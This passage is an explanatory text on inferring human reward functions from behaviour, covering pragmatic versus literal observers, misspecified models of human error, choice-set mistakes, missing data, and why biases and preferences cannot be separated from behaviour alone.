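So far, the pragmatic robot has had a correct model of how teachers behave. Milli and Dragan tested what happens with real teachers, using the coloured-tile demonstrations collected by Ho and colleagues. Given a demonstration, each robot picked the most probable of the eight reward functions.

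The model of a teacher adds a bonus to the reward $r$ for each step that raises the literal robot's probability for the true reward function:

$$r'_t = r_t + \kappa\,\big(P_{t+1}(\text{true}) - P_t(\text{true})\big)$$

The number $\kappa$ sets how much the person cares about teaching. Milli and Dragan used the settings that Ho and colleagues had found best matched the human demonstrations. When they simulated teachers with this model, the pragmatic robot was more accurate than the literal one, as the theorem requires.

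With real people, the literal robot was slightly more accurate than the pragmatic one even when they were trying to teach. The difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that a literal robot is better for teachers, but it gives no support for choosing a pragmatic one. Of the four pairings of person and robot, the least accurate was the pragmatic robot with people who were only doing the task.

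One possible reason is that people who are asked to teach don't always do it. Milli and Dragan checked which model fitted each participant better. The literal model fitted 89.7 per cent of the people only doing the task better, but the teaching model was the better fit for 70.0 per cent of those trying to teach. When the researchers simulated a group in which only 70 per cent taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, about ten points lower than when everyone taught. The literal robot's accuracy hardly changed.

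They also tried a model in which each person switches between teaching and doing the task from step to step. The best single estimate was that people followed the teaching model half the time, and the pragmatic robot was right 97 per cent of the time with simulated people who did so. Its accuracy fell back to 90 per cent with a separate estimate for each participant. These estimates formed two rough clusters, so there were real differences between people that the single estimate did not capture.

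Even at 90 per cent, the pragmatic robot would have beaten the literal one, so the mixture of teachers and non-teachers explains only part of the pragmatic robot's poor performance with real people. Milli and Dragan attribute the rest to "unknown unknowns", other, unidentified ways in which people depart from the model. This evidence comes from one grid task and one model of teaching, and a better model might help the pragmatic robot. But Milli and Dragan tried giving it the mixed model, which predicted people's actions much better, and the robot was no better at inferring rewards.

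### Better predictions, worse inferences

It seems odd that an observer could predict people better without understanding them better. Milli and Dragan give a small example in which the better predictor is actually worse at inference. We can put it in terms of the two cafés. Nine people each prefer one of the cafés, and on a given morning each goes left, goes right or stays in. Here is what they did, along with two models of how people with each preference behave:

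| | Goes left | Stays in | Goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 3 people who prefer the left café | 2 people | 1 person | 0 people |
| Model 1 for these people | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 2 for these people | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| The 6 people who prefer the right café | 0 people | 2 people | 4 people |
| Model 1 for these people | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2 for these people | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the behaviour exactly. It gives the nine actions a combined probability of $(2/3)^6(1/3)^3$, four times the $(2/3)^4(1/3)^5$ that Model 2 gives them.

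Now suppose an observer sees only the actions, starts with even odds for each person and has to infer the preferences. Both models identify the preference of anyone who goes out, so only the three people who stay in matter. Model 1 gives each of them a probability of 1/2 for their true preference, or 1/8 for all three together. Under Model 2, someone who stays in has a probability of 2/3 of preferring the right café. That is correct for two of the three, so the combined probability is

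$$\frac{1}{3} \times \left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^2 = \frac{4}{27} \approx 0.148$$

which is higher than 1/8. (The paper misprints the exponent as 3. That would give 8/81, which is lower than 1/8, but the correct figure supports the claim.)

Model 2 does better here because one of its errors cancels another. Two thirds of these people prefer the right café, but the observer starts with even odds. Model 2 exaggerates how often such people stay in, which moves the observer's conclusions in the correct direction. If the observer started with the correct odds, Model 1 would score 4/27 (about 0.148) and Model 2 would score 16/125 (0.128), so the better predictor would also be better at inference.

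This mechanism can't explain the result with the coloured tiles, where each participant demonstrated all eight reward functions and even odds were correct. But even with the correct odds, the model that predicts behaviour better can be worse at inferring rewards if both models are wrong. If only people who prefer the left café ever go there, a model can be badly wrong about how often they go without misleading the observer. A small error about who stays in can mislead the observer more. It is therefore safer to judge a model of people by how well it recovers rewards that the researchers already know. Milli and Dragan suggest fitting models directly for recovering rewards, although the calculation is harder.

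### Being able to steer the robot

In 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac replied that a pragmatic robot gives people more control over the outcome, even if its model of them is inaccurate. In the block task with $b = 0.2$, the literal robot always builds an L, but people can get either shape from the pragmatic robot once they know how it interprets each position.

This is an advantage when people use a robot repeatedly. A literal human who wants the L may get the wrong shape on the first attempt, but can put the block on top next time. Suppose people start teaching after the first wrong shape, and each new build is an independent draw with the same odds. The literal robot earns 1.6 per build. The pragmatic robot earns 2 per build, minus a single loss of 2 at the first mistake. Its average total is higher from the fifth build onwards.

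For a single build, the pragmatic robot still earns less with literal humans, at 1.2 compared with 1.6. People gain little from being able to steer a robot if they don't know that their actions steer it.

The grass example shows that a pragmatic robot can also be harder to correct, because it responds more strongly to what people do, including what they do by accident. Suppose someone who may walk on the grass takes the pavement on Monday without thinking about it, and crosses the grass on Tuesday. If both robots allow for a 1 per cent chance of a slip, the literal robot ends up 96 per cent sure that the grass is allowed. The pragmatic robot takes Monday's walk as a clear signal that the grass is forbidden, so Tuesday's walk only brings it back to 50 per cent.

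### Clicking to train the algorithm

Users of music and video services have long been able to teach an algorithm by what they play and like. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player to test whether people do this. They analysed the behaviour of 657 participants, who each listened to random songs in two five-minute sessions. The researchers told half of them that personal recommendations would follow, and the others that the study was about the general public's taste in music. Before the second session, some participants also read that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened.

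People who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes on average in the second session, and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds. They spent less time on each song, as we would expect if they were giving up some enjoyment to provide more feedback. People who read that the algorithm tracked likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, while those who read that it tracked listening time rated 6.4. The songs came from the same pool in every group, so an observer who took the ratings literally would wrongly attribute the effect of the instructions to differences in enthusiasm.

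Participants may partly have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues argue that this can't explain everything, because those who expected recommendations also made more use of controls that the instructions didn't mention, such as pausing and jumping ahead. The instructions about tracking had much the same effect whether or not people expected recommendations. This fits less well with calculated teaching, because someone who teaches only to get better recommendations has little reason to care what the algorithm tracks if they expect none. Habits from services such as Spotify might explain the result.

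Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their own algorithms or hide things from them. ChatGPT classed 47 per cent of the answers as clearly describing such behaviour, 28 per cent as not describing it and 25 per cent as unclear. These figures are rough, since the 47 per cent had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points over ten rounds of sorting. We also cannot compare them with the shares in the block task, because someone who sometimes likes a song to train Spotify may ignore the algorithm most of the time.

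The answers also show that a model of cooperative teaching would misread some users. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but clicked "like" on it to get more punk. A pragmatic observer could interpret this correctly, but a literal one would conclude that the participant enjoyed the song. Another participant clicks "like" on videos they dislike and "dislike" on videos they enjoy so that YouTube can't pigeonhole them. These clicks are also communicative, but an observer who trusts them as honest teaching would usually infer the opposite of what the participant prefers.

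People will even give up money to teach, though the amounts in the experiments were small. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or gets nothing. In the first experiment, with 213 people, participants who knew their choices would train an AI rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than other participants did. Their bonus was 5 per cent of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting $3 risked at most 15 cents. In a second experiment, people did the same when only others would meet the AI.

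In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), people trained an AI that would later respond to proposals, including their own in some cases. Accepting low offers would have earned them money at once, and could have earned them more later by teaching the AI to accept low offers from them. They still rejected unfair offers. They were teaching the AI fairness, but apparently without working out what would benefit them most. A robot that expected them to teach strategically would have misunderstood them, much as the pragmatic robot misunderstood the people on the coloured tiles.

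### Staying uncertain about intent

A robot doesn't have to decide in advance whether someone is teaching. Ho and colleagues note that an observer could infer a person's goals and communicative intent together. If the robot thinks that a share $q$ of people teach, it can average the two models:

$$P(R \mid a) \propto P(R)\,\big[q\,P_{\text{pedagogic}}(a \mid R) + (1-q)\,P_{\text{literal}}(a \mid R)\big]$$

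In the grass example with $q = 0.5$, a robot that sees a person on the pavement puts the probability that the grass is allowed at 0.2, compared with 1/3 for the literal robot and 0 for the pragmatic robot. With the earlier payoffs, crossing is worthwhile only above 0.25, so this robot goes round. It would cross if it thought that fewer than a third of people taught, which is also the share below which the literal robot is the better choice. In the block task, it also switches between the two robots' behaviour where the better choice changes, at $(1-3b)/(1-b)$. If its estimate of $q$ is correct, it does as well as the better of the two robots in both examples.

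It can do better than both if it also learns who is teaching, for instance from repeated steps back and forth over the same tile. But its estimate of $q$ may be wrong, and so may both of the models it combines. Milli and Dragan's mixed model was a version of this idea and didn't help with real demonstrations.

The approach has worked better with language. In the mushroom game of Sumers and colleagues, the simulated listeners then chose mushrooms themselves and learned from the results. After 25 choices, the listener that inferred how far ahead the speaker was thinking had lost 9.55 points compared with perfect play, the literal listener 10.23, and a learner that received no message 12.14.

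These results weigh against Milli and Dragan's, but the tasks differ in an important way. Every speaker in the mushroom game was trying to help, so the listener was uncertain only about how far ahead the speaker was thinking. The speaker's choice between an instruction and a description also gave the listener direct evidence of this. A robot watching someone walk along a pavement has much less evidence.

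### Training people to fit the model

If people don't behave as the robot expects, a designer can also try to change their behaviour. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach, and think simpler robots may be better for this. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) went further in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* and tried to make people's answers fit the algorithm. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of behaviours and an algorithm fits a reward function to their choices.

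The algorithm needs a model of what people compare when they choose between clips. The most common model assumes that they compare the total reward collected in each clip, and another assumes that they compare how good the decisions were. For example, suppose a person buys a winning lottery ticket in one clip and buys nothing in the other. Someone who judges by reward will prefer the first clip, while someone who judges by decisions may prefer the second, because buying the ticket was a bad bet.

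Participants first learned the rewards in a simple delivery game, then chose between short paths. When the screen showed each path's total reward, or how far its decisions fell short of the best ones, people's choices moved towards the model based on that measure, and the algorithm learned better reward functions. But these displays require the true rewards, which the algorithm is supposed to discover, so the researchers also tested two methods that a designer could use in practice.

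| Method | Model that people should follow | Did their choices move towards it? | Did the learned rewards improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in the same game | Total reward | Yes | No, they got worse |
| Training in the same game | Quality of decisions | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Total reward | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Quality of decisions | No clear change | Yes |
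| Rewording the question | Total reward | Slightly | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Quality of decisions | Not significantly | Yes |

Each condition had only 9 or 10 people, so the table gives at most a rough idea of what works. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating the quality of decisions and then learning a new game was too tiring, and participants in that condition reported more trouble concentrating. People's choices were also fairly close to that model without training, which left less room for improvement.

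Rewording the question takes the least effort. The researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to direct attention to decisions. But in a version of the game with random events, a question meant to make people consider where each path was likely to lead instead moved their choices significantly towards the decision-quality model.

These methods are meant to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. The experiments couldn't test whether they do, because the researchers had told participants what everything in the game was worth. A study of the ultimatum game gives some reason for caution. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) invited people back after they had trained an AI and told them that their choices would no longer train anything.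 These participants still rejected unfair offers more often than people who had never trained an AI, apparently out of habit. A robot that correctly treated their first choices as teaching would be wrong to treat the later ones the same way, and a literal robot could mistake the new habit for a preference they had always had.

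## How models of human error change the recovered reward

People overlook options, misjudge their chances and act on old information, whether or not anyone is watching. Every method of inferring preferences therefore needs a model of human error. If that model is wrong, the observer will adjust the inferred reward function to explain some of the mistakes.

Random noise and systematic error do different kinds of damage. Noise scatters a person's choices around the best one, so over many mornings the best choice is still the most common. A systematic error pushes the choices the same way each time. Someone who wrongly believes that the café on the left has closed will nearly always go right, and watching for longer only makes an observer surer that they prefer it. (Giving in to temptation is also a systematic error, and an observer who takes a teacher for a literal human makes one too.)

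### The wrong amount of noise

An observer who is wrong only about the rationality parameter $\beta$ recovers the rewards correctly except for their scale. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and the observer assumes it is 1, the observer estimates a reward gap of 0.5 in favour of the café on the left when the true gap is 1. A robot using this estimate to fetch the person's coffee still turns left.

The scale matters when the robot weighs the inferred reward against something it measures separately. If going left uses extra battery power worth 0.7, the trip is worthwhile because the true gap is 1, but a robot that infers a gap of 0.5 will decide against it.

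*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* works out the loss for a robot that scores itself partly on reward and partly on keeping its choices varied, with the balance set by the assumed noise level. For small mismatches, the loss is at most proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\beta_{\text{true}}}{\beta_{\text{assumed}}} - 1\right)^2$$

This factor is 0.01 for a 10 per cent mismatch and 0.04 for a 20 per cent mismatch. The same analysis shows that more demonstrations don't remove the loss, because they only make the estimate of the rescaled reward more precise.

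### Which wrong models still work

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors in the observer's model would still leave a usable reward function, given unlimited data. Their weaker standard for "usable" requires the recovered reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, and their stricter standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

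| The observer assumes that the person is | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None, and even a correct model can fail |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often | A wrong noise level only |

The two cafés illustrate the first row. If a person who prefers the left café goes right once by mistake, an observer who assumes the person always chooses the better option has to conclude that the cafés are equally good.

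In the second row, the observer recovers more of the person's preferences, but this may not be enough for a robot to act well. Suppose going left is worth 2 to a person, going right is worth 1 and going without coffee is worth 0. The person goes left on 70 per cent of mornings, goes right on 10 per cent and forgets about coffee on the other 20 per cent. A Boltzmann observer with $\beta = 1$ correctly infers that left is best. But it also infers that going right is worth 0.69 less than going without, because the person does it half as often. If the café on the left closes, a robot with this reward function will bring no coffee instead of going right.

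An observer's wrong assumptions about the task do more damage than wrong assumptions about how noisy the person's choices are. Skalse and Abate proved that if the observer has the wrong discount factor, or is wrong about where actions lead, none of the standard models can guarantee that the inferred reward has the right optimal policies. For example, suppose a person who never makes mistakes takes a coffee worth 1 now over a better one five steps later. If their discount factor is 0.9, the later coffee could be worth anything up to about 1.69. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 will conclude that it is worth no more than about 1.05, and may fetch the worse coffee even when both are equally close.

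This result depends on which reward functions the observer considers. If only one step in the task can carry a reward, patience doesn't affect which route is best, so a wrong discount factor does no harm. The test also fails a recovered reward function if its best policies differ from the true ones in any way. Skalse and Abate expected small errors in the discount factor to do little damage, but did not prove it. They returned to the question of how much harm errors do in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

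### False beliefs

Suppose a café across town sells coffee worth 1.5, but half the visits end with the person giving up on the queue. The café next door always has coffee worth 1. A person who thinks only one visit in ten fails expects 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 from crossing town, so they go. An observer who knows the real failure rate, and assumes the person does too, will conclude that the coffee across town must be worth more than 2. A robot that acts on this estimate will also cross town and get 0.75 on average instead of 1.

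The error in the inferred reward depends on the error in the model of the person, but an almost perfect model can still produce a badly wrong reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* for people who choose from a continuous range. For any model and data the observer has, they showed how to construct a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like, but whose true reward function is so far from the inferred one that the squared error is more than half of the largest possible.

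Suppose a person can put any amount of milk in their coffee, from none to a full cup. The observer's model is right about everyone except people who like their coffee black, who have a strong fixation on one exact amount near the top of the cup. The observer happens to see one of them pour that amount and wrongly infers that they love milk. The fixation covers such a narrow range that they rarely act on it, so the model still predicts almost all their behaviour correctly. Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the person has to be peculiar at exactly the points the observer happens to see.

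They also found a condition under which the error stays bounded. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward parameters, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ the person's real behaviour and $\tilde\pi$ the observer's model of it. Then, on average over possible data,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the model predicts the person's choices, averaged over the situations they encounter. The number $c$ measures how sharply the probability of an action changes when the rewards change.

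Suppose a person's pours of milk have a standard deviation of 1 centilitre and, because the jug is heavy, average 0.5 centilitres more than their favourite amount. An observer who doesn't know the jug is heavy overestimates the favourite amount by 0.5 centilitres. The divergence is 0.125 and $c$ is 1, so the bound on the squared error is 0.25, which equals the observer's actual squared error.

The condition is that the probability of each action is "strongly log-concave" in the reward parameters, which means its logarithm has a single peak as they change. An action that becomes less attractive as a reward rises must not become more attractive again as the reward rises further. This condition can fail even when people behave normally. Suppose the front door of an office leads to both a very strong coffee and a very milky one, while the back door leads to something in between. People with either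 extreme taste leave by the front, so a small error in the observer's model of how people choose doors can change its conclusion from one extreme taste to the other.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee can be too loose to help. Hong and colleagues derived a version for people with false beliefs about where their actions lead. It multiplies the size of the false belief by $2|A|R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In their grid experiments, with five actions, rewards of up to 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the multiplier is 75,000. Because a bound that large rules out little, the main reason for optimism is the experimental results.

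In the grids, moves went astray 30 per cent of the time. A simulated person could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or take a dangerous path past lava to a goal worth 3. People who underestimated how often moves went astray headed for the goal too readily, and impatient people stopped too soon. In both cases, a small error in the model of the person led to only a small error in the inferred value of the goal.

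The researchers then recorded 10 real people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer had to infer the pad's position from the flights, and its estimate improved steadily as the researchers changed its model of the player from near-perfect play towards the way these people flew. This is encouraging, but the observer had only one number to infer, and the researchers moved its model directly towards the players' real behaviour. A designer who corrects one bias at a time might not see such steady progress.

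These results are compatible with those of Skalse and Abate. Hong and colleagues assume that perfect data would identify the reward function, then measure how far off the estimate is, whereas Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward function and require the estimate to produce exactly the right optimal policies. A small error in the estimated reward can also make the robot earn much less of the true reward, because in some environments two nearly identical reward functions lead to very different optimal behaviour.

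### Options the person did not have

An observer can also be wrong about what the person could have done. Freedman, Shah and Dragan give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all they notice. A robot that thinks the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet beside it will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied this kind of mistake using the formula for reward-rational choice, which Jeon and colleagues had introduced a year earlier to cover demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and other kinds of feedback:

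$$P(c \mid \theta, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(c)}[r_\theta(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C}\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(c')}[r_\theta(\xi)]\big)}$$

The choice set $C$ contains the options that the observer believes the person was choosing among. The grounding function $\psi$ maps each option to the courses of events $\xi$ it might lead to and their probabilities, which lets the observer calculate the option's expected reward. When someone compares two videos, the choice set is the two videos, and $\psi$ maps each one to the events it shows. When a robot learns from the state of a room, the choice set is all the states the person could have left the room in.

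The choice set affects the conclusion through the sum in the denominator. Suppose an office has two coffee machines, one making coffee of quality 2 and the other of quality 1, and a person uses the better one. The observer is unsure whether the person likes good coffee (the reward equals the quality) or dislikes it (the reward is minus the quality). It starts with even odds and assumes that $\beta$ is 1.

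| Qualities the observer thinks were available | Probability that the person likes good coffee |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (correct) | 73% |
| 1, 2, 4 and 5 | 12% |
| 2, 4 and 5 | 4% |

In the last row, the person seems to have picked the worst coffee on offer, so the observer concludes the opposite of the truth.

Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in small grids containing lava, using 24 pairs of real and assumed choice sets for each type. They measured regret, here how much less reward the robot earned than one that knew the person's real options. Negative regret means that the mistake helped.

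| Could the person really choose the best option on either list? | The robot's mistake | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options the person didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options the person didn't have | 0.228 |
| No | Does both | 2.059 |

The median regret was 0 in every row, so most of these mistakes didn't change what the robot did. A few cases, with regret as high as 24.7, account for the large average in the last row. In one example, the simulated person had only two long routes through lava and took the slightly better one. The robot compared that route only with shorter ones that had less lava, and inferred that the person liked both lava and long walks.

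The first two averages cancel because swapping the real and assumed lists turns one mistake into the other. Freedman and colleagues proved that the average must be zero if the person would choose the same option from either list and each pair of real and assumed lists is as likely to occur as its reverse. Real people probably don't satisfy the second condition, since a shopper is much more likely to miss a dull packet than a robot is to forget it exists. When they simulated a more realistic bias, with the person considering only routes that end at the goal, the regret was 0.666. They suggest that a robot should list too many options rather than too few, because this makes the worst kind of mistake less likely.

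### When asking for help is missing

An observer can make this kind of error about the office worker who asks a colleague for coffee. Physical movements alone don't show what the request is worth, but the grounding function makes its value calculable by mapping "ask the colleague" to a 90 per cent chance of coffee and a 10 per cent chance of none. With the earlier rewards (2 for coffee, −1 for the walk and −0.1 for asking), the request is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7.

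Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the observer starts with even odds that the person wants coffee or that coffee is worth nothing to them. The observer then sees them ask for coffee on three mornings.

| How the observer treats a request | Its probability if the person wants coffee | Its probability if they don't | Probability that they want coffee, after three requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| As one of three options: stay, go or ask | 0.60 | 0.40 | 77% |
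| As staying, with going as the only alternative | 0.27 | 0.73 | 5% |

The second observer would have done better to ignore the evidence and keep its even odds. It also has no sign that anything is wrong. Freedman and colleagues point out that a robot can easily detect a choice that isn't on its list, and should then fall back on safe behaviour. An observer who records a request as "stayed at the desk" gets no such warning, because staying is on the list.

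Adding a request to every list of options isn't safe either. Suppose walking has a reward of −3, the colleague is on holiday, and the person stays at the desk. An observer who knows about the holiday puts the probability that the person wants coffee at 43 per cent. An observer who thinks the person could have asked the colleague puts it at 22 per cent, because someone who wanted coffee would probably have asked. A long list of options reduces the risk of disaster, but the observer still needs to know when help is available.

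### What the records leave out

Sometimes the observer knows the options but not the information the person used to choose among them. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe doctors who give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. A quarter of the patients have low blood pressure, but the records don't include blood pressure. An observer using standard IRL might conclude that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the doctors made a poor choice.

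The doctors choose B three times as often as A, so a Boltzmann observer with $\beta = 1$ would infer that they value B over A by 1.1. A robot with this reward function would give B to every patient, including those who need A. More records of the same kind would not help, because they would show the same split. An office worker who walks to the café only when a colleague is away would look similarly inconsistent to an observer with no record of when the colleague was in.

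Rawat and Rust point out that the best policy in a fully described task is rarely random, so apparent randomness in people's choices can be a sign that the data omit something. But the economists' usual formula allows only for passing influences, so it doesn't cover low blood pressure, which can last throughout a patient's treatment and affect every decision.

Benac and colleagues ask how much information would have to be missing from the records for the doctors' decisions to look nearly optimal, but they don't try to recover it. Their method first finds the reward function that best explains the recorded data. It then keeps that function fixed and adjusts the rewards of particular treatments in particular conditions for each patient, using the smallest total adjustment that explains the remaining decisions. A large total suggests that the records are missing something important, and that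 others should use them with caution.

The result assumes that the doctors make expert decisions. Careless doctors with complete records could produce the same data, and the method would then wrongly infer that information was missing. Assuming expertise is more reasonable for intensive-care specialists than for someone choosing lunch, though even specialists have habits and biases.

### People who are still learning

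Someone new to a neighbourhood may try both cafés for a few weeks before settling on one. Suppose they choose the left café on 10 of the first 20 mornings, while they are still trying both, and on 15 of the next 20. A Boltzmann observer that uses only the later mornings infers that the left café is better by 1.10. If it pools all 40 mornings, it infers a gap of only 0.51, because it treats the early visits as evidence that the person is nearly indifferent.

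Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, studied what an observer can infer about the preferences of a person who is still learning. They considered two kinds of learner. For a *no-regret* learner, the average loss per decision, compared with always taking the best action, falls toward zero. For example, the total loss might be 10 after 100 decisions and 100 after 10,000, so the average falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The other kind makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on reward estimates that become accurate over time.

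An observer can learn which action is best for a no-regret learner by predicting that the learner's most recent action is best. In a task with a single repeated choice, the observer's total loss is then at most 1 more than the learner's. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that no method can reliably recover the rest of the reward function. If someone happens to start with the left café and never leaves, they have no regret whether the other café is almost as good or terrible, so the observer can't tell from their behaviour which is true.

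A Boltzmann learner reveals more because they never stop making mistakes. In the long run, how often they choose each café shows how far apart the two cafés' rewards are. The observer can therefore recover the whole reward function, apart from a constant added to every reward, by matching its estimate to the average frequency of each choice. The early mornings matter less as the observer collects more data. The proof assumes that the observer knows $\beta$ and that the learner's estimates converge quickly enough, which would be hard to check for a real person who might still be changing their mind.

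### Why a biased person can reveal more

Other biases, like a learner's mistakes, might make people easier to understand. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested this by simulating people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and overconfidence about their control over events. They used simulations because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check an inference against it.

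In one simulation, a driver approached other cars with one of four reward functions, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, merging between two cars. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead merged if they cared little about speed, but left the road to overtake if they cared a lot.

An observer who knew the driver's planning horizon gained 0.696 units of information about the rewards from the short-sighted driver, but only 0.004 from the far-sighted one. Identifying one of four equally likely reward functions takes 1.386 units, so the short-sighted driver revealed about as much as the answer to one well-chosen yes-or-no question.

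This happens because good plans often suit many preferences. A careful person may take an umbrella whether they hate getting wet or mind it only slightly, while someone who underestimates the chance of rain will take one only if they really hate it. Chan and colleagues found the same effect in 20 small, randomly generated tasks. With enough data, every bias they tried except one could, at some strength, make inference better than perfect rationality did. The exception was a model of loss aversion that also compresses large rewards.

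The benefit disappears if the observer doesn't know about the bias. When the observer assumed that biased people were Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions were sometimes worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. In one grid, a short-sighted person went to a small reward nearby because they couldn't see a larger one further away, and the observer inferred that the two rewards were nearly equal.

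But the observer didn't need an exact model to do better. In many cases, knowing the type of bias was enough to beat the Boltzmann assumption, even when the observer had the strength of the bias wrong. An observer that assumed the person discounted the future too steeply also did better when the person actually planned only a few steps ahead. This supports Hong and colleagues' more hopeful results, although both studies relied mostly on small simulated tasks with biases the researchers had chosen.

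### Limits on error instead of a model of it

An observer may be able to assume only that human errors stay within a limit, instead of modelling them in detail. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use several imperfect demonstrators with the same aim. Someone states the most reward each demonstrator might be losing, and the observer keeps every reward function consistent with all of these limits.

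Suppose two assistants fetch coffee for the same manager. One always goes left and loses at most 0.5 per trip compared with the best choice, so the café on the right can be better by at most 0.5. The other always goes right and loses at most 0.2, so the café on the left can be better by at most 0.2. The cafés must therefore be fairly similar, however many trips each assistant makes. But if the first assistant made 90 trips and the second made 10, a Boltzmann observer who pooled the trips would infer that the café on the left is better by 2.2.

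Kim and colleagues proved that methods based on noise or on ranking the demonstrators can keep a fixed error in cases where their own method becomes arbitrarily accurate. This holds even for methods that give each demonstrator a separate noise level. In their method, each new demonstrator can only narrow the set of possible reward functions, and the true one always stays in the set if the limits are correct. But the set may also include useless reward functions, such as one that gives everything the same value, so the observer needs another rule to choose from the set.

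If a stated limit on a person's error is too strict, the observer may rule out the true reward function. An instructor can estimate how far a trainee falls short of an expert because the instructor already knows what the task is for. Estimating how far someone falls short of their own preferences is much harder when the observer is still trying to infer those preferences.

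## Whether biases and preferences can be learned together

A wrong model of human error distorts the inferred reward function, so it would be useful to learn the errors and the preferences from the same behaviour. Evans and colleagues did this by choosing among a few biases that they had written down in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer could manage without such a list. They argued that it could not:

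1. A person's policy is what we get by applying a *planner* to a reward function. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases.
2. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy.
3. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function, even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation.
4. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because some absurd combinations of planner and reward function are almost as simple as any combination can be.
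5. The combination that people would find reasonable is more complex than these.
6. The observer therefore needs assumptions about the planner or the reward function that it can't get from behaviour.

In symbols, the observer knows the policy $\pi$ and looks for a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ such that

$$p(R) = \pi$$

To prove step 2, we can choose a planner that returns $\pi$ whatever $R$ is. For example, we could claim that an office worker who walks to the café on the left every morning hates coffee, as long as we add that their planner produces this behavior regardless of what they want.

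Closing the café for a week could show how much a rational person likes the other one, but it doesn't help separate a person's biases from their preferences. The policy already includes what the person would do if the café closed, so any combination of biases and preferences that fits the policy also explains that choice.

Hedging gives a robot little protection when it doesn't know what a person wants. Suppose it can bring coffee or tea, and each has a reward between −1 and 1. The robot's largest possible loss is 2, which happens if it brings a drink worth −1 when the other is worth 1. If it tosses a coin to choose between those drinks, it still loses 1 on average. With any other odds, it loses more than that on average either with this person or with someone who has the opposite taste. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show more generally that, whatever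 a robot does, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the largest possible loss.

### Three absurd explanations

Three combinations fit any policy that doesn't involve chance:

| Planner | Reward function | How often the person makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Never |
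| Fully anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Always |
| Indifferent: produces this policy whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | Never, because nothing matters to them |

A robot that accepts the rational explanation will copy the person, including mistakes such as missing trains and burning dinners. One that accepts the anti-rational explanation will do anything except what the person does, and one that accepts the indifferent explanation has no reason to do anything.

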